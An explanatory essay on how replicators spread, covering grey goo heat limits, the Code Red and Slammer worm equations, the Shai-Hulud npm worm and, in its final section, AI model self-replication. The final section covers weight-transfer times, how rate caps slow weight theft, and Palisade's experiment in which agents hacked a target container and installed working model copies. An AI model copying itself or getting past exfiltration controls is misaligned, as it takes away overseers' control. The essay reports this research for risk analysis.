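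Robert Bradbury, who had commented on the paper before publication, replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that nearly reversible operations save energy but have to run slowly. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast. The objection is sound, but slower copying would delay the conversion less than one might expect. Suppose that heat per kilogram falls in proportion to speed, as it does with simple friction. A machine that used 0.1 MJ per kilogram would then take 1,000 times as long to copy itself, about 28 hours. Seventy-six such periods add up to 88 days, and the machines would never give off enough heat to reach the limit at 300 K. The conversion would therefore take about three months instead of seven, and there would be much less heat by which to detect it.

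The estimated time depends just as directly on the amount of living matter. According to *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*, a 2018 census by Bar-On and colleagues put the Earth's biomass at 550 billion tonnes of carbon, about 450 billion of it in plants. That is half of Freitas's figure and would produce half the heat, so the 7 months become less than four and the 20 months become ten.

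The same correction shortens the unhindered growth in the first calculation by only one doubling, or 69 seconds, but under a fixed heat limit the total time is proportional to the biomass. The biomass estimate could be far off. *The sizes of life*, which sorts the world's biomass by organism body size, gives 95 percent confidence bounds that span about a factor of ten for large organisms and a factor of a hundred for small ones.

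Even with Freitas's own inputs, 7 months looks too long. He limits the machines' total mass to $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms, the mass of all the carbon there is, but his heat calculation includes the heat from building four times as much in the last cycle alone. At 500,000 tonnes per second, building $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms would take about four weeks.

The energy supply also implies a shorter time. Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release about $10^{23}$ joules, a fifth of the heat he assigns to the last cycle. Solar power could supply the rest, but the heat balance already includes all sunlight, so using it would not warm the planet further. At $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts, the Earth could shed $10^{23}$ joules in about three weeks. The 7-month figure is therefore better read as an upper bound for machines that require 100 MJ per kilogram, and three or four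 weeks as the more consistent estimate. With the 2018 figure for carbon, this estimate falls to about 12 days.

Other simplifications shift the estimate in both directions. Freitas leaves out the greenhouse effect and assumes that the Earth reflects no sunlight, so he gets a temperature of 281 K instead of the real average of about 288 K. He notes that a more realistic value for $\varepsilon$, 0.69, would lengthen the last cycle by about 40 percent, but that holds only at high temperatures. At 300 K, a surface with that value could not radiate away all the sunlight that the formula assumes, let alone any heat from machines.

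The formula also assumes that all the heat leaves as radiation. The oceans and the top kilometre of land could absorb $10^{23}$ joules and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. Freitas argues that most of the heat would not reach them, because the machines would be sitting on leaves and wood, wrapped in a thin, insulating layer of still air. If all the heat stayed in the living matter and the machines, it would raise their temperature by about 5,000 degrees. A fast-growing patch could therefore cook the living matter it feeds on long before the whole planet became warm.

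In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas had used a much stricter limit of $10^{15}$ watts, close to the level at which climatologists thought the polar ice might melt. At a typical operating power, that allows about $10^{11}$ kilograms of active nanomachines, or 10 kilograms for each of 10 billion people. A careful civilization would stay within this limit, but heat would stop a runaway replicator only at temperatures that spoil the material it consumes or break its parts.

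### Whether anyone would notice in time

Freitas concluded from the heat limit that fast replicators would give off enough heat to be detected, and that replicators cool enough to escape notice would take so long to spread that people would have time to respond. Very slow replicators would also have to consume the biosphere faster than it regrows, and he estimated that it can replace between 0.4 and 10 percent of its mass in a year. He recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite, and judged that every scenario he had examined appeared to permit early detection.

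Finney thought the 20-month scenario absurd because it requires the machines to eat the whole biosphere without anyone noticing anything except the temperature. Bradbury agreed that people would notice much sooner, but defended the figure as a general limit. A day later, Finney made a more damaging argument, which assumes that the machines are already spread thinly around the world before they start to multiply in earnest, and that they don't try to keep the Earth cool. Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, calculates that they make up only about 0.0001 percent of the biomass by the time their heat is enough to warm the planet by 4 °C. After six or seven more doublings, they would give off enough heat to bring the surface to the boiling point of water. This would kill everything before the machines finished converting the remaining biomass, which would take three weeks.

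Finney rounded generously, and with less rounding the gap is about five doublings, or six minutes at 69 seconds each. The conclusion about warning time still holds, but the one about boiling needs correcting because a planet takes time to heat up. Freitas gives the heat capacity of the atmosphere as $5 \times 10^{21}$ joules per degree. Even if all the heat stayed in the air, the machines would need about two weeks at full output to bring its average temperature to 100 °C, although they would heat the plants and soil next to them much sooner.

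Because of the same delay, average temperature would not give a useful warning. When the machines reached the output that would eventually boil the oceans' surface, they would have released only about $4 \times 10^{19}$ joules in total, enough to warm the atmosphere by less than a hundredth of a degree. Only a direct search for warm spots might detect the machines in time.

Bradbury held that existing sensors could detect very small hot spots, and that machines turning living matter into something else would change the light it reflects and the gases around it. Finney replied that enough monitoring can detect anything in principle, but that widely scattered sites might produce no noticeable hot spot. If a replicator's copy time were 100 seconds, sensors able to detect a population a millionth of the size would add only 14 e-folding times, or 23 minutes, of warning. If the copy time were a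 day, they would add two weeks.

In one of Freitas's scenarios, airborne machines live on sunlight and carbon dioxide from the air, with an e-folding time of about 2,750 seconds. They would grow exponentially until they began to shade one another, two days after the first machine appeared. They would dim sunlight at the ground by 1 percent, about the smallest change that instruments of the time could detect, only three and a half hours before the shading began. Freitas suggests that sensitive dust counters might find the machines when they had reached a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which would extend the warning to about 14 hours.

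Freitas's proposed defense for this case is a fine net that other nanomachines would carry down through the atmosphere. A single pass would take about 24 hours, though he thinks faster filters are possible. He also points out that the emergency would become less urgent once the machines shaded one another, because sunlight would then limit their total output and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Machines that used rock for material and sunlight for energy would be slower still, taking about 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere.

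Another objection is that the heat limit applies to converting living matter into machines, while people care about whether the living matter survives. On another mailing list, McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, observed that replicators could convert a tenth of what they destroyed and leave the rest for later, so destruction would spread about ten times as fast as the heat limit suggests. He thought the calculation should start from the least energy needed to disable an organism plus the energy to build the machine that does it. No one in the exchange worked this out, but the total must be far below 100 MJ per kilogram. Freitas considered machines that would first multiply quietly and then stop copying and only destroy, and he advised finding them before they made the switch.

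Detection does not stop anything by itself either. McCluskey mentions AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as cases in which people saw the problem early and suffered badly anyway. Freitas gives the size of the defending force that would hold replicators at a constant number:

$$M_{\text{defenders}} \geq \frac{t_{\text{destroy}}}{\tau}\,M_{\text{replicators}}$$

Here $t_{\text{destroy}}$ is the time one defending machine needs to find and disable one replicator. If a defender needs 10 seconds and the replicators need 100 seconds to copy themselves, the defenders must have a tenth of the replicators' mass. Freitas thinks the defenders would usually have the advantage, because they can be ready in large numbers beforehand, they do not have to reproduce while fighting, and breaking a complicated machine takes less energy than building one. But if the replicators double every 69 seconds, so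 does the defending mass required, and defenders who are not already in place would soon be too few. Bradbury accepted this. He thought deployment would take days to weeks if weapons were stockpiled, so 7 months to respond would be as good as 20, but that without preparation even 20 months would not help.

Freitas's most ambitious defense would inspect every animal, plant and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. He estimates this would take $10^{21}$ monitoring machines with a combined volume of 1,000 cubic metres, drawing about 10 gigawatts. Finney objected that this is among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the paper's replicators are less efficient than grass. Bradbury granted that the paper should have treated early and mature nanotechnology separately. Freitas and Merkle report that Bill Joy, the computer scientist whose essay on dangerous technologies had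 prompted much of the debate, found such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it.

The critics accepted the calculation of the heat limit but disputed the inference drawn from it. A limit of weeks or months on complete conversion does not guarantee weeks or months of warning, because heat begins to slow replication only at the end of an exponential phase that lasts a couple of hours.

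### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Drexler came to think that the scenario was a distraction. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, and that a desktop factory with nanoscale fabricators fixed inside it would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of free-living assemblers. The factory could make parts for more factories, so production could still grow exponentially, but the fabricators would stop working if someone unplugged or removed them.

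If the factory is the better product, nobody has a commercial reason to take on the hard engineering of a free-living replicator. In a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology lists five abilities that such a replicator would have to fit into one tiny package: moving around, keeping out chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying and reading a full set of blueprints, breaking down whatever food it meets, and building copies. A factory needs to build, but it can get purified ingredients and instructions from outside. The center concludes that molecular manufacturing carries no risk of producing grey goo by accident. Freitas had similarly written in 2000 that replicators able to eat the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise by accident.

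Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" and regretted giving it such a catchy name. If he could start again, he would describe desktop factories from the beginning, so that people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet. He thought the greater danger was what people would deliberately do with powerful technologies amid economic and military competition.

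This was a change of view about incentives, and Drexler still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication. Freitas and Merkle make the same distinction, noting that somebody may build a machine even if it is undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary. They cite the people who release computer viruses that others have written. In 2000 Freitas had called for an immediate international moratorium on artificial life in hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and replicate on their own. Phoenix and Drexler likewise wrote that building anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited".

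## Finding hosts over a network: Code Red and Slammer

For the worms that crossed the Internet in the early 2000s, the slow part of spreading was finding the next host. Copying took almost no time, and the infected computers supplied the energy. Slammer's whole program fitted into one small packet of data, which a fast connection can send in about 30 millionths of a second. Yet an infected machine needed several seconds to infect another, because nearly all of its packets went to addresses with no vulnerable machine.

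Slammer and its predecessor, Code Red, were scanning worms. A machine infected with one picks network addresses at random and tries to infect whatever is there. If a computer there runs the vulnerable software, it becomes infected and starts scanning too. The worm spreads without waiting for anyone to open a message or click on anything.

### The scanning equation

Internet addresses of the time were 32 binary digits long, which gives $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. Suppose that $K$ of them belong to vulnerable machines, that $N$ of those machines are already infected, and that each infected machine scans $s$ addresses per second. The infected machines then make $sN$ scans per second between them. Each scan has a chance of $(K-N)/2^{32}$ of reaching a machine that the worm can still infect, so

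$$\frac{dN}{dt} = sN\,\frac{K-N}{2^{32}} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right), \qquad r = \frac{sK}{2^{32}}$$

This is the logistic equation, with the growth rate now expressed in measurable quantities. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived the curve for Code Red and fitted its growth rate to data. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), wrote the rate as the scan rate times the number of vulnerable hosts, divided by $2^{32}$.

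At the start of an outbreak, a single scan succeeds with probability $K/2^{32}$. That was about one in 12,000 for Code Red and, if it had 75,000 possible hosts, one in 57,000 for Slammer. A scanning worm makes up for these low odds by scanning very often.

The number of vulnerable machines limits how many a scanning worm can infect and also affects how fast it spreads. With more vulnerable machines, the worm finishes sooner because more of its scans succeed, whereas a bacterial colony takes slightly longer to fill a larger flask. At Code Red's rate of about 6 scans per second from each infected machine, a worm starting from one machine would need about 7 hours to infect half of 359,000 vulnerable machines, but only about 50 minutes to infect half of 3.59 million.

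The equation describes an average outbreak, and luck in the first few infections can shift the whole curve earlier or later. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours, it had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80 percent in the fastest 5 percent of runs. For a worm that starts from one machine, the standard deviation of this shift is about 1.3 e-folding times, or roughly 45 minutes for Code Red and 11 seconds for Slammer.

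### Code Red: waiting for replies

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. Its first version, which appeared on 12 July 2001, spread slowly because of a mistake. Every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so they all scanned the same lists of addresses, and new copies mostly tried machines that earlier ones had already tried. According to Staniford and colleagues, it grew linearly. A week later, someone released a version in which each copy scanned different addresses. Moore, Shannon and Brown reported in *Code-Red* (2002), a study for CAIDA, an Internet measurement group in San Diego, that this version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

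Each copy of Code Red scanned about 6 addresses per second, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues comparing the two worms. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, the scanning equation gives a growth rate of 1.8 per hour. Staniford and colleagues got the same value by fitting the logistic curve to the scans that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. In their Code Red study, Moore and colleagues got 1.6 per hour by fitting a much larger dataset.

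That study also reports about 11 probes per second from each infected machine, which would make the growth rate 3.3 per hour, twice the observed rate. The difference probably arises because a computer resends a connection request that gets no answer. Several probes can therefore go to one address, but the equation counts only new addresses as scans.

Code Red scanned slowly because it had to open a connection to a machine before it could infect it. It ran 99 scanning processes in parallel, and each had to wait for a reply or give up before trying another address. At 6 scans per second in total, each attempt took 16.5 seconds on average. A working machine replies within a fraction of a second, so the processes must have spent most of that time waiting on addresses that never replied.

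Engineers call such a worm latency-limited, because delay sets its scan rate. A faster connection would not have helped, since sending six 40-byte connection requests a second uses less than 2 kilobits per second, a small part of what a telephone modem could carry. More processes would in principle have shortened the search, but each one takes memory and processor time, which limits how many a computer can usefully run.

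Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July, as programmed, and started again on 1 August. This time Staniford and colleagues fitted a growth rate of only 0.7 per hour. The program had not changed, so they inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to slightly less than 40 percent of what it was in July.

Other measurements agree only partly. Moore and colleagues saw about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77 percent of the July total. Their survey of machines infected in July found that owners had patched only about a third before the worm returned. But in the following two weeks, no more than 143,000 addresses, 40 percent of the July total, were active in any ten-minute period. Many infected computers seem to have been office machines that people switched off in the evening. A worm can only find machines that are on, so its growth rate depends on how many vulnerable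 machines are running at the time.

### Slammer: sending without waiting

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, through a flaw that a single packet could exploit with no prior exchange. The whole worm fit in that packet and was 404 bytes long, compared with about 4,000 bytes for Code Red. An infected machine could send a packet to one address and go straight on to the next, so its scan rate depended on its connection's bandwidth.

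A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 30,000 such packets each second. The highest rate directly observed from one machine was 26,000 per second. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives an average of about 4,000 scans per second during early growth, which is almost 700 times Code Red's rate and uses about 13 megabits per second. Slammer had perhaps a fifth as many machines to find as Code Red, so the equation predicts that it grew only about 140 times as fast.

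With 4,000 scans per second and 75,000 vulnerable hosts, Slammer's growth rate should have been 4.2 per minute, but the early data fit a rate of 6.7. The worm would have needed about 120,000 vulnerable hosts to grow that fast at the same scan rate. This is possible, because 75,000 is a lower bound. Alternatively, the hosts infected first may have had faster connections than average.

Because the researchers could not count infected machines directly, they used network telescopes, which are blocks of mostly unused addresses where almost all arriving traffic is unwanted. Together, CAIDA and its partners effectively watched one address in 16,384. If a worm chooses addresses at random, one in 16,384 of its scans should arrive there, so multiplying the observed scan rate by 16,384 gives the rate for the whole Internet. Their best record of the first minutes came from an unused network at the University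 of Wisconsin that logged every packet, although it failed briefly 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak.

Mistakes in Slammer's random number generator made infected machines harder to count. Each copy of the worm went round a fixed cycle of addresses that covered only part of the Internet. Some cycles contained none of the addresses that network telescopes monitored, so the telescopes never detected the machines scanning those cycles. The total scan rate is still reliable, because a copy's chance of starting in a cycle was proportional to the cycle's length, which spread the scans evenly across many copies.

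Network telescopes recorded 74,856 addresses infected with Slammer in the first half hour, the source of the figure "at least 75,000". The claim that Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes is inferred from the total scan rate, because the telescopes could not show when each machine was infected.

### How Slammer slowed itself down

Slammer's growth matched the scanning equation for about the first 40 seconds. The total scan rate then began to lag the equation's prediction. It peaked at about 55 million scans per second after roughly three minutes. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, so the average copy must have slowed from an early rate of 4,000 scans per second to about 730 or fewer.

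Infected servers at the same site shared its link to the Internet, and a single server could often send data much faster than that link could carry it. Once the link was full, further infections at the site added no scans to the worldwide search. For example, behind a link of 10 megabits per second, one infected server could send about 3,100 scans per second to the outside world, and ten infected servers could send no more than that in total.

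In *Preliminary results using scale-down to explore worm dynamics*, Weaver, Hamadeh and colleagues (2004) tried to reproduce this decline by simulating a smaller model of the Internet. They found that the model had to include both the clustering of infected machines at sites and the large differences in link speed.

When the total scan rate stops growing, the shape of the outbreak changes. If all the copies together make $S$ scans per second, the number of new infections per second is

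$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{S\,(K-N)}{2^{32}}$$

Once the total scan rate stops rising, additional infected machines no longer speed up the spread. The number of vulnerable machines not yet infected then falls by a constant proportion in each unit of time. At 55 million scans per second, it halves every 54 seconds and falls by 90 percent in three minutes. Slammer reached that rate about three minutes after it began spreading, so it would have been nearly finished by six minutes.

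Moore and colleagues say that at this rate the worm would scan over 90 percent of the Internet in a little more than ten minutes. Their estimate looks conservative, because evenly random scans would cover that much in only three minutes. However, some scans must have failed to reach machines behind congested links, which would have slowed the last infections.

Slammer infected most of its vulnerable hosts, but those were a tiny fraction of the machines online. It mainly saturated the links connecting individual organisations to the Internet. Weaver and colleagues report that the backbones, the high-capacity lines between major networks, "generally kept up", although there were several reports of disruption there too. A few infected machines were often enough to cut off a site. Some Bank of America cash machines stopped working, as did the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre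 in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled some flights.

Slammer also made rare software a more attractive target. Before 2003, attackers had thought that a scanning worm needed more than about 20,000 possible hosts, because random scans rarely find a host in a smaller population. At 4,000 scans per second, a worm with 20,000 possible hosts would have an e-folding time of 54 seconds. It could infect most of them in about a quarter of an hour if its traffic did not saturate its own links. *Inside the Slammer Worm* more cautiously estimates under an hour.

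### Checking the doubling times

The usual figure for Slammer's doubling time, 8.5 seconds, is too long for a worm that searches at random. Moore and colleagues estimated that each infected machine infected 7 others per minute, which gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. Their 8.5 seconds is much closer to the e-folding time, which is 60/7, or 8.6 seconds.

The curve in *Inside the Slammer Worm* supports the shorter time. Its growth rate is 6.7 per minute, which by the same arithmetic gives an e-folding time of 9.0 seconds and a doubling time of 6.2 seconds. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004), four of the six researchers later called 8.5 seconds a "time constant", which normally means an e-folding time.

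If Slammer infected 75,000 hosts and each sent 4,000 scans per second, its doubling time would have been 10 seconds. But 75,000 is a minimum count, so this estimate shows only that the worm grew at least that fast.

Code Red has the same problem. Both Slammer papers give its doubling time as 37 minutes, and the slides say about 40. Someone probably mistook the e-folding time for the doubling time, since CAIDA's fitted growth rate of 1.6 per hour gives an e-folding time of 37.5 minutes. The doubling time is 26 minutes at that rate and 23 minutes at the other fitted rate, 1.8 per hour.

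The measured peak rate of new infections can help decide between doubling times of 37 and 26 minutes for Code Red. Under the logistic equation, new infections peak at a rate of $rK/4$, when half the vulnerable machines are infected. With 360,000 machines, the peak would be about 1,700 new infections per minute for a doubling time of 37 minutes and 2,400 for 26 minutes. Moore and colleagues observed more than 2,000 per minute, which the longer doubling time cannot explain. Their telescopes lost some data near the peak, so the true maximum may have been higher.

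| | Code Red, 19 July 2001 | Slammer, 25 January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Scans per second per copy | About 6 | About 4,000 at first |
| What limited scanning | Waiting for replies | Bandwidth |
| Growth rate fitted to data | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | 6.7 to 7 per minute |
| E-folding time (arithmetic) | 33 to 38 minutes | 8.6 to 9.0 seconds |
| Doubling time (arithmetic) | 23 to 26 minutes | 5.9 to 6.2 seconds |
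| Doubling time given in the papers | 37 or 40 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

With the correction, Slammer would have needed about a minute to grow from one infected machine to 1,000, instead of 85 seconds. The correction hardly changes the time to infect nearly every vulnerable machine, because congested links limited the later spread.

Both worms spent most of their time guessing addresses that had no vulnerable machine. Staniford and colleagues estimated how fast a worm could spread without guessing by simulating one that already knew the addresses of a million vulnerable machines. It infected 95 percent of them in 510 milliseconds. In their data, a packet took 103 milliseconds on average to cross the Internet, so such a worm would spend much of its time waiting for packets to arrive. No one had reported a worm like this in the wild. The result is a lower bound on the time a worm needs to spread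 through a population of that size. Slammer took about a thousand times as long to infect fewer machines.

### Uneven connections and the epidemic threshold

A random scanner can reach any address as easily as any other. Many replicators instead spread along existing connections, as a disease does between people who meet or an e-mail virus between people who write to each other. Some people have far more of these connections than others, which can greatly affect how easily an infection persists.

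Suppose an infected computer passes a virus along each of its connections at a rate $c$, and its owner removes the virus at a rate $m$. If every computer has $k$ connections, the reproduction number is about $ck/m$. The virus keeps spreading only if this number is above 1, so $c/m$ has to exceed $1/k$, which is called the epidemic threshold.

If some computers have many more connections than others, the virus reaches them more often, because more paths lead to them. They then pass it to more computers in turn. The number of connections therefore counts twice, and the average has to be weighted accordingly. With $\langle k \rangle$ for the average number of connections and $\langle k^2 \rangle$ for the average of its square, the condition becomes

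$$\frac{c}{m} > \frac{\langle k \rangle}{\langle k^2 \rangle}$$

For example, in a network of 100,000 computers where 99 percent have 4 connections and 1 percent have 400, the average is about 8. If every computer had 8 connections, $c/m$ would have to exceed 0.125 for the virus to persist. In the uneven network it only has to exceed 0.005, so owners would have to remove the virus about 25 times as fast to make it die out.

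In *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) extended this to scale-free networks, where the number of connections per node varies so widely that there is no typical value. In the kinds they studied, $\langle k^2 \rangle$ keeps rising as the network grows, so for an infinitely large network the threshold falls to zero and even a weakly infectious virus can persist. They suggested this as a reason some computer viruses survived for months at low levels after antivirus software could remove them.

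In the main model, the share of computers infected at any time falls extremely fast as the virus becomes less infectious, so even with a threshold of zero, a weak virus can persist while infecting less than 1 percent of the network. Real networks are finite, which gives them a small but positive threshold.

The effect is different for random scanners, even though the machines they infect have very unequal connections. A server with a fast link sends many more scans than a home computer, but it is no easier to find, because the worm picks addresses evenly. The growth rate therefore depends on the average scan rate, not on the average of its square, so the threshold is the point at which each copy makes new infections as fast as people remove copies.

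Code Red spread far too fast for patching to contain it. Early in the outbreak, each copy infected 1.6 to 1.8 machines per hour, or about 40 per day. In the last week of July, the share of patched machines rose by only 1.5 percentage points a day. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore and colleagues, makes the same argument about worms in general. Kephart and White had shown that limited defenses can contain a computer virus below a critical infection rate. But worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than those viruses, while people still repaired machines at about the same pace.

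A worm that scans addresses at random still spreads through an unevenly connected network. Using a map of 11,582 networks that made up the Internet in July 2001, Moore and colleagues calculated that the ten best-connected ones lay on 88 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines. A few companies therefore carried most of the worm's traffic, but this didn't slow it because their networks had capacity to spare.

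### Effective distance

Connections also determine where an outbreak arrives first. In the Middle Ages, plague moved across Europe as a wave, usually reaching nearby places before distant ones. Air travel has broken this pattern for modern diseases, since a city on another continent may receive more travellers from the site of an outbreak than a nearby town does.

Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, restored the pattern by measuring distance in traffic instead of kilometres. If a fraction $P$ of the travellers leaving one place go to another, they define the effective distance between the two as

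$$d = 1 - \ln P$$

The length of a route is the sum of the distances of its legs, and the effective distance between two places is the length of the shortest route. If 0.1 percent of travellers from a city fly directly to a town, the direct route has a length of 7.9. If half of the city's travellers go to a hub, and 5 percent of those leaving the hub go to the town, the two legs have distances of 1.7 and 4.0, for a total of 5.7. The disease will probably reach the town through the hub because that route is shorter.

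The logarithm appears because the number of infected people at the source grows exponentially. If a route carries a tenth of the traffic, an infected traveller can be expected on it only once ten times as many people are infected, which takes 2.3 more e-folding times. Cutting traffic on a route by 90 percent therefore delays a disease with a doubling time of three days by about ten days.

Brockmann and Helbing tested the idea on a network of more than 4,000 airports, using simulations and the arrival times of SARS in 2003 and H1N1 influenza in 2009. Arrival times followed effective distance much more closely than geographic distance. The order in which a disease reached different places depended mainly on the network and where the outbreak started. The disease's infectiousness changed the speed of spread but had little effect on the order.

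For the same reason, a map of Slammer's spread shows no wave. Every address was equally likely to receive the next scan, so all vulnerable machines were at the same effective distance from the first one. South Korea had 12 percent of the recorded victims and the United States 43 percent, which reflects where the vulnerable machines were, not how far they were from the source. Location did affect the spread of Code Red II, a separate worm of August 2001, because it sent only one scan in eight to a random address and the rest to addresses close to the infected machine's own.

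### Too many addresses to guess

Random scanning depends on the address space being small. At their peak rate of 55 million scans per second, Slammer's copies together made as many scans in 78 seconds as there are addresses in IPv4, which uses 32-bit addresses. Its successor, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses. A single standard IPv6 subnet, such as one home or office network, has $2^{64}$ addresses, or about 18 billion billion. Scanning one subnet at Slammer's peak rate would take about 10,600 years.

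The growth rate falls in the same proportion, because the scanning equation divides by the size of the address space. Even if a million vulnerable machines shared one IPv6 subnet and each copy of the worm made 4,000 scans per second, the e-folding time would be 146 years. The first copy would almost certainly disappear before it found a second host.

A link a thousand times as fast would still leave the e-folding time at almost two months, even on a subnet with a million machines, which is far more than real subnets contain. But the calculation applies only if addresses are scattered at random and the worm has to guess them. Some administrators assign addresses in simple sequences, which are much easier to guess. Machines also have to know one another's addresses to communicate, so a worm can spread through existing connections without searching the address space.

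### A worm that spread through shared code

The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, spread through infected software packages instead of scanning for hosts. The packages were on npm, a public library of ready-made JavaScript code. When a developer installed one, the worm searched for the developer's login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages the developer maintained. Anyone who installed those could spread the worm in the same way.

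The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (2025) reported in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. One of them had about two million downloads a week, while many npm packages have almost none. In this kind of uneven network, a few very well-connected members make an infection hard to eliminate.

A second version of the worm followed in November 2025. It published stolen credentials in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, so its activity was unusually easy to count. The security company Wiz found more than 25,000 of these repositories, belonging to about 350 users, and for several hours it saw about 1,000 new ones every half hour.

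Adding a steady 1,000 repositories every half hour is linear growth. If the count had instead grown exponentially from 25,000, starting at that rate, it would have doubled in about nine hours, compared with six seconds for Slammer. Neither the linear rate nor the nine-hour doubling time measures how fast the worm itself spread, because there were about 70 repositories per user and the count mostly reflects repeated thefts from the same accounts.

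Shai-Hulud could copy itself in seconds, but each copy then had to wait until a person or an automated system installed the package. It also had to reach a machine whose owner had permission to publish packages, which most programmers who use npm lack. The size of the address space didn't affect its spread, because victims installed the infected packages themselves.

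## How long one AI copy takes: weights, messages and bandwidth

Slammer needed almost no time to send a copy because it was only 404 bytes long. An AI model is far larger, and nearly all of it is weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. The weights must be present wherever the model runs, and copying them to a new machine can take from a minute and a half to most of a day.

AI agents can also multiply without moving weights. An agent can open another session on a service that already runs the model, or send a message that draws other running agents into its project. In the second case, the project multiplies, and the recruited agents host it much as infected computers host a worm. Sessions and messages involve little more than text, so they can spread much faster than weights, but they depend on machines that somebody else runs.

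### Moving the weights

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, has 122 billion parameters, or learned numbers. Its weights take up about 119 gigabytes (GB), roughly one byte per parameter. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists a much larger open model with 1,000 billion parameters, which would take up a terabyte (TB) at one byte each.

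The shortest possible transfer time is the size in bits, at eight bits per byte, divided by the speed of the connection.

| Connection speed | Slammer, 404 bytes | 119 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second (Mb/s) | 32 millionths of a second | 2 hours 39 minutes | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) | 3 millionths of a second | 16 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 Gb/s | 0.3 millionths of a second | 95 seconds | 13 minutes |

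The 119 GB model is about 300 million times the size of Slammer, so it takes about 300 million times as long to send over the same connection. Storing each parameter with half as many bits would halve the time, but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

The slower of the two machines' connections also limits the speed of a transfer. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. At an upload speed of 20 Mb/s, sending 119 GB takes 13 hours. Sending to several machines at once does not increase the total rate, because the transfers share the same upload capacity.

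Public download sites remove this limit. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models, sends out weights from its own servers, so each new machine can receive them at its full download speed and the sender only has to pass on instructions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in Palisade Research's copying experiment. Most successful agents copied the weights from their own machine, but some fetched them from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it.

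A laboratory can greatly slow the theft of its secret weights by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. Replies to users can still get through because they are much smaller than the weights. A reply of 1,000 words is about 6 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as much data as 170 million replies. A cap of 1 Mb/s allows 20 such replies a second, but a terabyte would take 93 days to get out at that speed. Busier servers need a higher cap, which gives less protection. At 100 Mb/s, a terabyte takes 22 hours. A cap also delays only the first copy, because weights that have left the laboratory move as fast as any other file.

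### Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues at Palisade tested ten models in more than 1,000 runs. Most runs used two containers, isolated compartments that behave like separate computers, on a single server. One held the agent, and the other held a web application that the researchers had made easy to break into. They gave the agent written instructions to get into the second container and set up a working copy of a model there, together with the software that lets it act as an agent. The agent then worked without human help. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

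| Model | Successful copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
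| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, so such figures go out of date quickly. The headline rates exclude runs in which the models refused the task. Counting those runs cuts GPT-5.4's rate by more than half.

Palisade had the Claude and GPT agents install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than copy themselves, because their own weights stay on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. The 81 percent is therefore Opus 4.6's success rate at installing a weaker model, and any Qwen copies it made would copy themselves at Qwen's lower rate.

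On targets this easy, more runs failed at the copying stage than at the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 9 of those 30. In half of the 30, the second agent meant to do the copying never started. Qwen3.6-27B moved its weights in 27 of the 28 runs in which it got control, but failed to get the model running in 11 of those 27.

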